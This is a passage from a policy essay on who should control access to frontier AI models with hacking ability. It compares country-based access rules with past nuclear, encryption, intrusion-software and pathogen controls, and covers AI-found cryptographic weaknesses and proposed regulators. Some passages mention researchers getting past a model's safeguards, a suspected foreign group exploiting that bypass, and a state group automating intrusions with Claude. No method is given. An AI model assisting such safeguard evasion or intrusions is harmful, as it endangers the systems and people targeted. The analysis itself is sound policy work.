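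Another criterion, which Anthropic published for Glasswing, is the importance of the software that an organisation maintains. It favours countries with big software suppliers over countries that mostly buy software. India qualifies easily. Infosys, for example, makes Finacle, a widely used banking system. Before the June expansion, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were already checking their software for weaknesses that Mythos might expose, according to unnamed officials cited in Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

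The security of the recipient's systems is also a factor. Anthropic requires every Glasswing member to have secure systems but has not published the standard they must meet. The EU is trying to address this concern with a secure testing platform, which Techzine reports should be ready by the end of 2026.

The last is the risk of diversion, where the capability ends up with someone other than the approved user. Anthropic's ownership rule is a published criterion for this risk. The US government cited diversion in its June order but announced no way to measure it.

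These criteria can conflict. A close ally may run its hospitals on badly protected computers, while a neutral country may have an excellent security agency and a supplier whose code runs in a hundred banks. Which country a developer would choose depends on whether it gives more weight to alliances or to software. Neither the companies nor the US government has said which criterion takes priority.

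*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that tiers of access can be reasonable but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and how someone denied access can object. A foreign government has no formal answer to any of these questions, and even American companies struggle to answer them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread confusion about the trusted partner program, while calling membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

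### The case for limiting access by country

The best argument for country limits is that some dangers come from the customer's government rather than the customer. A developer can check a company's staff, passwords and purpose, but it cannot change the law the company operates under. More careful vetting does not help if a government can secretly order an honest company to hand over its account.

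Enforcement matters too, because the threat of punishment deters misuse much more in some countries than in others. American prosecutors can investigate a customer in Ohio and ask Britain to extradite one in Leeds, but they have little hope of bringing one in Moscow to trial.

There is also an argument for giving the United States access before its allies. Friendly governments spy, and an agency that receives a model for defence could use it to find zero-days in American software. A short head start would let the owners of that software fix these flaws before anyone else could use the model to look for them.

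Every additional user also adds some risk of theft. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.5% chance each year of letting an attacker use the model. With 50 organisations, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 22% (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). With 200, it is about 63%. This is a good reason to expand slowly. But a well-run Dutch bank could easily be safer than a small American water company, so the risk supports a country limit only if foreign organisations are more likely to lose control of the model, or if the damage is harder to contain when they do.

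The argument is therefore strong against countries that can force companies to serve hostile intelligence services, and much weaker against allies. It could justify giving the US government a few weeks' lead over Britain, but not treating a British tester like a Russian one.

### What allies lose

European officials complained that no EU institution could see the flaws Mythos was finding in software their banks and governments relied on. The Next Web argues that each day of delay kept European agencies from checking and repairing their own systems.

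This is partly right. Most Glasswing members maintain software others use, so a bank in Milan benefits from their repairs without having access. But members were unlikely to check software the bank had written for its own use, or a national tax system, so the owners of such systems needed access or help from someone who had it. Access alone also doesn't repair flaws. Anthropic itself says the bottleneck is now confirming, reporting and patching them, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments are putting too much effort into restricting models and too little into this work.

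Dependence is a longer-lasting problem. A country that builds its defences around an American model can lose access to it over a dispute the country has no part in. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wrote that the EU was "queuing" for access and that the Fable 5 shutdown had shown Washington could close even that queue overnight.

European law offers only limited protection. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require access to a model in order to evaluate it, so The Next Web goes too far in claiming that the Act has no mechanism to make an American company share its most powerful model with European regulators. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told IAPP that the EU would use its new powers from August to get access to Mythos "if needed". But those powers don't give ENISA, or a hospital in Lyon, the right to use the model every day to find flaws.

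Some European companies have responded by trying to build their own models. BNP Paribas and the French developer Mistral began work on an alternative to Mythos during the dispute. RUSI reports that a British group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doubts that such projects will bring full independence. They will also take time, and a country that has to buy its chips from American companies would still depend on US export policy.

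The third objection is that restrictions push customers towards China. RUSI and the Stimson Center both make this argument. Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, which nobody can later switch off. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

These examples show that buyers have an alternative, but not that American restrictions made them choose it. Qwen and DeepSeek are also cheap and easy to adapt, and would attract customers even if the United States had never restricted a model. The June shutdown probably increased their appeal most among governments, which have to plan for the worst a supplier might do. If those governments switch, the United States also loses some ability to monitor misuse.

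### Why nationality is a weak proxy

Rules about countries are easiest to apply to organisations, which have registered addresses and owners. They work much less well for individuals, because a person's nationality doesn't show where they live or whom they work for. A Chinese-born engineer at a Toronto hospital may have no connection with the Chinese government, and an American with gambling debts may sell access to a stranger.

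The legal categories are also confusing. Two Indian colleagues in California can have different rights if only one has a green card, because green card holders do not count as foreign persons. Someone with both American and Russian citizenship is not a foreign person either.

It is difficult to check online whether a user is from a trusted country. A virtual private network can disguise a user's location, and a payment card shows only where someone banks. A developer could ask for a passport, but a dual national would choose which one to show, and a permanent resident would need a different document. Businesses are even harder to check, because one API key can serve a whole company and its contractors. The developer sees only requests from the company's software and has to trust the company to know who is behind them.

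The people a country rule is meant to stop are also the best able to avoid it. A student in Tehran may give up if she can't sign up, but an intelligence service can set up a company abroad, steal an account or pay someone in an approved country. RUSI cites a case from late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about 30 targets using Claude, a commercial model that Anthropic did not offer in China.

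Country rules still make attacks harder, and they make it harder for a large company in a barred country to use a model openly. Published rules could do this while affecting fewer innocent people. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could create a public export classification for models with specified technical abilities. It could then use the existing country groups to require licences for embargoed countries and exempt allies. A bank in Milan could check whether it needed a licence without sending anyone to San Francisco.

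## What do earlier disputes over nuclear, encryption and biological research show?

A public list of controlled AI abilities would have precedents. Since 1946, US officials have restricted information and products that could help someone build a nuclear weapon, hide messages from spies, break into computers or spread disease. Some of these controls have lasted decades, while others collapsed within a few years.

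Controls on a technology are easier to maintain if the technology is expensive to copy, if officials can describe it precisely enough for exporters to recognize it, if defenders do not need it, and if no rival already has it. The table compares the earlier cases with AI on these four points.

| | Can people copy it? | Can a rule list it precisely? | Do defenders need it? | Does a rival have it? |
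|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials and equipment | Only with years of work and large factories | Yes, by physical properties | Seldom | A few states do |
| Encryption software in the 1990s | Instantly | Yes, by key length | Yes, everyone does | Yes, foreign firms sold it |
| Intrusion software | Easily | Not without including testing tools | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous pathogens | Samples multiply, but need skilled handling | By name, though new variants escape the list | Yes, for vaccines and surveillance | Many occur in nature |
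| Closed frontier models | Only if someone steals the weights or imitates the model | Poorly | Yes | Often within months |
| Open-weight models | Instantly | Poorly | Yes | Yes, once published |

### Nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Information enters the category automatically and stays there until the government removes it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Read literally, the act covers even a bomb design that a private citizen works out from library books.

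The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, decided which nuclear information to release by judging whether publication would create an undue risk to national defence and security. The government trusted people with the rest if they had passed a background investigation and needed it for their work.

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, tested the rule in 1979. He worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. The government learned of the draft and asked a federal court to stop publication.

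Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. A mistaken ruling for the government would harm free speech, but he feared that a mistaken ruling against it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The magazine could challenge the decision in court, but the government filed some of its evidence in secret. Defence lawyers with security clearances could read that evidence but not discuss it with their clients. Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article.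 The government dropped the case the next day, so no appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

Five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs by then, and they had needed far more than the basic principle. Controlling ideas has therefore been less useful than controlling equipment and materials. Seven governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main international system for controlling equipment and materials, after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

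The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes two lists. The first covers items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and a buyer must accept international inspections to get them. The second covers dual-use goods, and was added in 1992 after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. One item on it is maraging steel that can reach a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals. Manufacturers use maraging steel in aircraft and in centrifuges that enrich uranium. An exporter can test a sample to find out whether the steel needs a licence.

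The group now has 48 member governments, which agree on the lists by consensus and then issue their own licences. An exporter that is refused a licence has to appeal to its own government. Politics also affects which countries the members trust. In 2008, the United States persuaded them to exempt India from the usual requirement to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, although India had never signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

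Nuclear controls resemble compute thresholds more than tests of a model's abilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, much as a developer can count training operations. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes very little, whereas the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year.

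Few organisations can afford to build an enrichment plant or a closed frontier model, but a stolen model is easier to use than stolen centrifuge designs. After the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took such designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, Pakistan needed years of industrial work to make use of them. Someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product and need only enough computers to run it.

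The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on defence. Officials can keep bomb materials from nearly everyone without leaving them more exposed to nuclear attack. If they do the same with a hacking model, many people will lose a means of protecting themselves, because a hospital, for example, could use the model to find flaws in its software.

### Encryption

In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition. The State Department licensed exports with advice from the NSA, which wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Approval depended mainly on the length of the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message.

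A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values. From 1992, US officials quickly approved ordinary commercial products with 40-bit keys for export, so Netscape offered its browser with 128-bit encryption to Americans and 40-bit encryption to most foreign customers.

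The export limit was precise, but it soon stopped making sense because a determined attacker could break any product that complied with it. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version of Netscape in eight days, mostly using idle workstations. Three years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

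The government made exceptions for users it trusted, such as banks. From the end of 1996, it also let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would allow officials with legal authority to obtain the keys. This gave companies a commercial reason to build the access the government wanted.

Export officials struggled to separate software from ideas. When the engineer Phil Karn asked about a cryptography textbook, the State Department told him he could export it freely. It then classed a floppy disk with source code from the same book as a munition, even though a foreign reader could type in the code from the printed pages. Karn challenged the decision, but the arms export law barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list.

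Daniel Bernstein had more success with a constitutional argument. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper. The State Department told him he needed a licence, so he sued in 1995. The district court ruled for him, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one.

In *Bernstein v. United States*, the panel reasoned that the Constitution protects source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It also found that the licensing rules gave officials "boundless discretion" over that speech, with no firm deadline for a final decision and no review by a court. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the government changed the rules before the court could decide.

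In January 2000, the Commerce Department, which had taken over encryption export controls from the State Department, largely abandoned limits on key length. After a single technical review, companies could sell consumer products with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries. Programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits and foreign competition had both added to the pressure for change. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

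US limits on exporting strong encryption weakened security long after they ended. In 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which tricked browsers and websites into using the weak encryption that US companies had once built for export. Many servers still supported that encryption, so Americans were exposed to the attack too, although their government had intended the weaker protection for foreigners.

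Open-weight models resemble 1990s encryption most closely, because foreign developers publish their own and nobody can recall a copy. The developer of a closed model can cut off a user, which Netscape could not do with software already on someone's computer. Encryption mainly protected its users, and the government restricted it because it blocked surveillance. A hacking model can cause harm directly, so the case for restricting it is stronger.

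Bernstein's arguments would only partly help an AI developer. The panel limited its ruling to source code and did not decide whether the Constitution protects software that only machines can read. Model weights are closer to that kind of software, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of an idea. But the panel's objection to open-ended official discretion applies well to the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which came with no published criteria or right of appeal.

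### Intrusion software

Governments tried to control hacking tools more than a decade before Mythos. In December 2013, the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to their list. They worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, which used it against journalists and dissidents.

The entry defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled products specially designed to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They exempted the intrusion software itself so that people with infected laptops would not become exporters whenever they carried them across a border.

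The definition describes spyware accurately, but it also covers much of what defenders use, including tools for authorised break-in tests and the working attacks that researchers include in reports to prove a flaw exists.

The US Commerce Department published a draft rule for comment in May 2015. The rule would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused licences for products that included or supported zero-day attacks. Under the deemed export rule, a security team with staff of several nationalities might have needed a licence for a conversation in its own office.

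Security researchers and companies objected in more than 260 comments. Google warned that it might need to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Researchers argued that licensing delays would leave known flaws unrepaired for longer and help attackers, who would not apply for licences. That September, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with. In December, 125 members of the House of Representatives asked the White House to reconsider.

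The department did not put the draft into force. Instead, the United States went back to the other members, who agreed on narrower wording in December 2017. The controls on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. The controls also no longer applied to exchanging information needed to respond to an attack.

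Commerce finally introduced its own rule in October 2021, effective the following March. It allows most security exports without a licence but is much stricter about government customers in countries such as China and Russia. It also withdraws the exemption if an exporter has reason to know someone will use the product on a computer without its owner's permission. The department had shifted its focus from what a product could do to who would use it and for what.

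Of the four cases, intrusion software is the most like AI models that can hack. Both are dual-use, and officials could not define intrusion software in a way that covered only the attackers' version. Trusted-access schemes respond to the same problem by checking a user's identity and purpose.

The 2015 dispute also shows the value of a public draft. The officials who wrote it probably did not expect it to interfere with flaw reports, but the people who send those reports noticed within weeks. By contrast, only invited companies could comment on the White House's framework for reviewing AI models. But the 2015 draft was part of a slow process, which took more than eight years from the first international text to a US rule in force. If AI rules took that long, developers would release many generations of models in the meantime.

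### Biology

H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic and which mutations health authorities should watch for.

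The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers before publication. The board weighed the benefits to science and public health against the danger that someone would use the methods to cause harm. In December 2011, it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could advise the authors and the journals but had no power to block publication.

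The board also wanted the government to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. This would have been an early trusted-access scheme, but nobody found a practical way to run it. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, comply with export and freedom-of-information laws, and stop recipients from passing on a document that anyone could copy.

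In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The following month, the board considered revised versions and heard new information, some of it not public. The revisions made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air in Fouchier's experiments had not died. The board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's.

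Some members disagreed strongly. Michael Osterholm, who voted in the minority, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received it. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

Nobody could formally appeal the board's advice, but the public could see its recommendation and argue about its reasons. The board changed its recommendation in just over three months. An AI company can similarly change a model's class after new tests. It can also tighten safeguards or withdraw the model after release, whereas nobody can withdraw a method from people who have already read it in a scientific paper.

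The United States regulates the pathogens themselves more formally. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the health and agriculture departments, keeps a public list of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins. To hold them, a laboratory must register, name an official responsible for compliance, meet security rules and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person who needs access. The law automatically excludes some people, including those convicted of serious crimes and most citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. Laboratories and individuals can appeal a refusal in writing.

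This system controls both where the work is done and who does it, so it goes further than a check on whoever opened an account, but it cannot eliminate the danger from insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an approved scientist at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before a trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove he sent them. The government responded to the attacks by tightening access, and later added continuing checks on the reliability of people who work with the most dangerous agents.

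A list of names also has gaps. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, using DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox was not on the US list. Scientists can also give a virus new properties that its name does not reveal. AI models are even harder to list by name, because further training or better tools can change what a model can do while its name stays the same.

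US policy has moved towards judging research by its likely results. A March 2012 policy covered seven types of experiment, such as making a disease more transmissible, on 15 listed agents. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace it within 120 days. His executive order also stopped federal funding in countries such as China and Iran for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens more harmful properties. Scientists who break the new rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

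The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy. By then, NIH had suspended dozens of studies, reportedly including some tuberculosis research that its own staff had not considered dangerous. Researchers had to apply a broad definition of dangerous research before they had detailed instructions for doing so. AI developers face a similar problem when the government does not publish its threshold for reviewing models.

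### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One exploits a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in everyday use, so publishing the details put few people at risk.

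Anthropic handled a more sensitive result differently in November. An unreleased model had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards. Those standards are meant to resist quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. The company showed the result to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

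The outside cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which published an assessment alongside Anthropic's papers on November 30. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, explains that the attack would take more computation than known attacks against two main post-quantum standards, so it posed no practical threat to them. But rumours had spread while the group was preparing its statement, and some people took its mere existence as a sign of disaster. Knodel argues that journalists and officials should wait for the established disclosure process to finish.

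Two days later, the NSA announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use, and it urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to post-quantum standards immediately. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

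The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their own methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted internal access to the findings and promised stronger safeguards to stop models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

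The companies' statement mentions informing only the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about their progress, in talks with the administration that dated back to the summer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists on December 3 that the country had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as confirming that the discovery was new and valid.

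Some companies also knew more than the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as writing that his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two methods that protect much of the internet. NSA guidance suggested that RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit key could serve as a temporary measure. Defenders needed this advice, but it also gave attackers an idea of where to look.

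### How this resembles the disclosure of software flaws

When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, normally allows 90 days. The researchers then publish the details so that others can check the repair and learn from the mistake. Without a deadline, a company could leave the flaw in place indefinitely.

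Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first part of this practice. They reported the weaknesses privately, discussed when to announce them and told people how to protect themselves. But no single company maintains an encryption algorithm, so banks, phone makers, governments and millions of websites have to replace it in their own systems. The two companies expect to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, while Britain wants its highest-priority systems to migrate by the end of 2030. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish.

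A repair also cannot protect information that someone has already copied. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed judging the urgency of migration by adding how many years the information must stay secret to how many years migration will take. If a hospital needs four years to migrate and its records must stay private for ten, the last records sent under the old system need protection until year 14. If attackers could break that system in year eight, they could read any records they had saved, even though the hospital finished migrating four years earlier.

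This makes an early warning valuable, but it doesn't settle when the companies should publish their methods, and the joint statement gives no date. Most organisations would still be using the old algorithms after 90 days, but if the companies waited until every hospital and small business had migrated, independent cryptographers might not see the work for a decade.

The reports also differ in who receives them. Someone who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, which wants to fix it. Anthropic and OpenAI told a government whose NSA might prefer to exploit the weakness, as it has done before. The agency kept a Windows flaw for its own use for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted British hospitals, among many other victims. In the Anthropic and OpenAI case,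 however, the NSA publicly told people to stop relying on vulnerable encryption.

The four-point comparison has mixed results on whether the companies were right to withhold their methods. A mathematical attack may fit into a few pages, so anyone who obtained it could copy it. Officials can identify the work precisely, but even naming the algorithm gives away a clue. Defenders, however, can protect themselves without the method if they know which encryption to replace, because the post-quantum standards already exist. Withholding the method therefore harms them much less than withholding a model that finds flaws in their own software.

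Cryptographers still need the details to confirm that the new standards do not share the weakness. The companies say the standards do not, but outsiders cannot verify this. The review group that examined Anthropic's lattice result could be a model. A few independent experts could check the work and publish a conclusion without revealing how the attack works.

How long the secret will last is also unclear. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that other well-equipped laboratories could do the same. This is less informative about laboratories with weaker models or less computing power. Earlier secrets in cryptography lasted very different periods. British intelligence discovered the method now called RSA in 1973, and academics in the United States invented it independently in 1977. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking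 ciphers, from the public for more than 15 years.

### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA has also tried to limit new cryptography research by AI companies. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei, however, reports that it is unclear whether every company complied.

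According to the same Reuters sources, the NSA is considering three further measures. People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research would need US security clearances. The agency would get a first look at important code-breaking results. Companies would have to make it harder for their customers to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether the measures would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

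Government review before publication has a precedent in cryptography. In 1981, a group of academics and officials convened at the NSA's request recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. One member, George Davida, dissented. In 1978, the government had briefly placed a secrecy order on one of his inventions, which it withdrew after protests. Researchers could ignore the scheme, and academic cryptography continued to grow.

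The clearance proposal is closer to the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons. One of the Reuters sources said that the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. That is a serious drawback in a field where companies employ experts from all over the world. Protecting a nuclear secret is also more useful, because anyone who learns it still has to obtain the material for a bomb, whereas someone who learns how to break an encryption algorithm may need only computing power.

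Critics think the restrictions would hurt defenders more than attackers. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that they could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, expects foreign AI companies to do the work that Americans cannot, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the unnamed sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, while the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

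The NSA's best argument is that a short delay can still be useful. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' research, but China could not steal a practical attack that no company had yet worked out. VandeHei also reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Doing so before people had replaced the vulnerable algorithms would create a danger that might otherwise have arrived later.

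But a pause helps only if organisations use the time to migrate. It also has to end eventually, because cryptographers gain confidence in an algorithm by repeatedly trying to break it. If they cannot use the strongest AI models to attack the post-quantum standards, a rival may find a flaw before they do. Anthropic and OpenAI argue similarly in their statement, although they cooperated with the government on what to disclose.

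OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accepted the government's authority over who sees sensitive code-breaking work and when. *The Progressive* could fight an injunction, and Bernstein could sue over a licensing rule, but when a company pauses its research after a private request, researchers there who disagree have no published order to challenge in court.

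## Who should decide?

During 2026, companies and US officials settled most disputes over dangerous AI models in private. People who want a different arrangement disagree about who should decide instead. Some want developers or security agencies to decide, while others prefer a regulator, private auditors or an international body. Another group would restrict models far less, whoever decides.

### The positions and who holds them

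The case for letting developers decide is that they know their models best and can act before anyone else knows there is a problem. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders "a head start before malicious actors had access to similarly capable models". No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. But the leading developers no longer ask to decide alone. On December 2, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

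Trump administration officials defend the government's power to step in, because security agencies hold secret intelligence and can act within hours. The Atlantic Council quotes an unnamed White House official who told Politico that the June export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If officials suspect that foreign spies are already using a jailbreak, they can't wait for a hearing or publish everything they know. Unlike companies, they also answer to an elected president.

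Supporters of a regulator want Congress to write the rules and courts to enforce them. ARI argues that releasing a dangerous model "should not rest on a developer's unilateral judgment". Wheeler also argues, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, that labs need outside rules if their decisions are to serve the public. The Atlantic Council wants public criteria because "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around". The criteria would define which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would evaluate models, and the export control office could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding.

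*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), an early version of this idea, went further. It suggested that developers might need licences for the computing cluster, training and release, because thieves could steal a model before it went on sale. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, is another reason to start licensing before release.

Members of Congress have drafted several laws of this kind. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a narrower proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), who writes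 for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto and hopes this will produce light rules.

Licensed private auditors are a compromise between self-regulation and a single regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies. A developer could choose to have one of them certify that it meets a heightened standard of care, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but generally not the developer.

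Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, whereas competing certifiers could try different methods. He wants them to examine whole companies, because developers update their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. He says he is aiming for "a modicum of order" rather than complete control.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in July 2026 for a US-led standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Hassabis called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", and that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body.

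The case for an international body is that a model released in one country can harm people in any other. An American regulator cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and a French hospital has no say when the US government shuts down a model the hospital uses. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed that an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency should eventually inspect the most powerful systems, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea.

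China may have its own reasons to agree to limits. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026). The two governments might agree on a narrow rule about publishing models with these abilities. They are much less likely to let foreign inspectors examine their best unreleased models.

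People who favour fewer restrictions argue that defenders and the public need access. The Stimson Center favours a strategy that "fortifies systems, supports openness, and distributes control". Baptista and Chen report that the Chinese developer Z.ai wants open-source programmers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools too. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the company's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes people who built a speech model for the Māori language and a tool that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves. He writes that none of them asked permission or could have rented what they made.

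Krikorian's examples are a good argument for open models in general, but neither project needs a model that can break into a browser. Z.ai's argument is more relevant, because a small security team may need that ability. The Stimson Center concedes that restricting Mythos temporarily may have been right, so it disagrees with Anthropic mainly about how long restrictions should last.

### Who has the information?

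Nobody had all the relevant information in the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic knew how its safeguards worked, Amazon's researchers had found a way past them, and officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group was using it. A regulator with legal powers could demand evidence from all of them, but would need staff who could understand it. Smith warned in 2024 that this expertise was concentrated in companies and universities.

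Outsiders can measure a model's abilities well once they have the model. CAISI and AISI both tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, without having to rely on figures from its developer, Z.ai. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* found that the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the same on tests of individual skills, although GLM-5.2 did worse on AISI's simulated networks.

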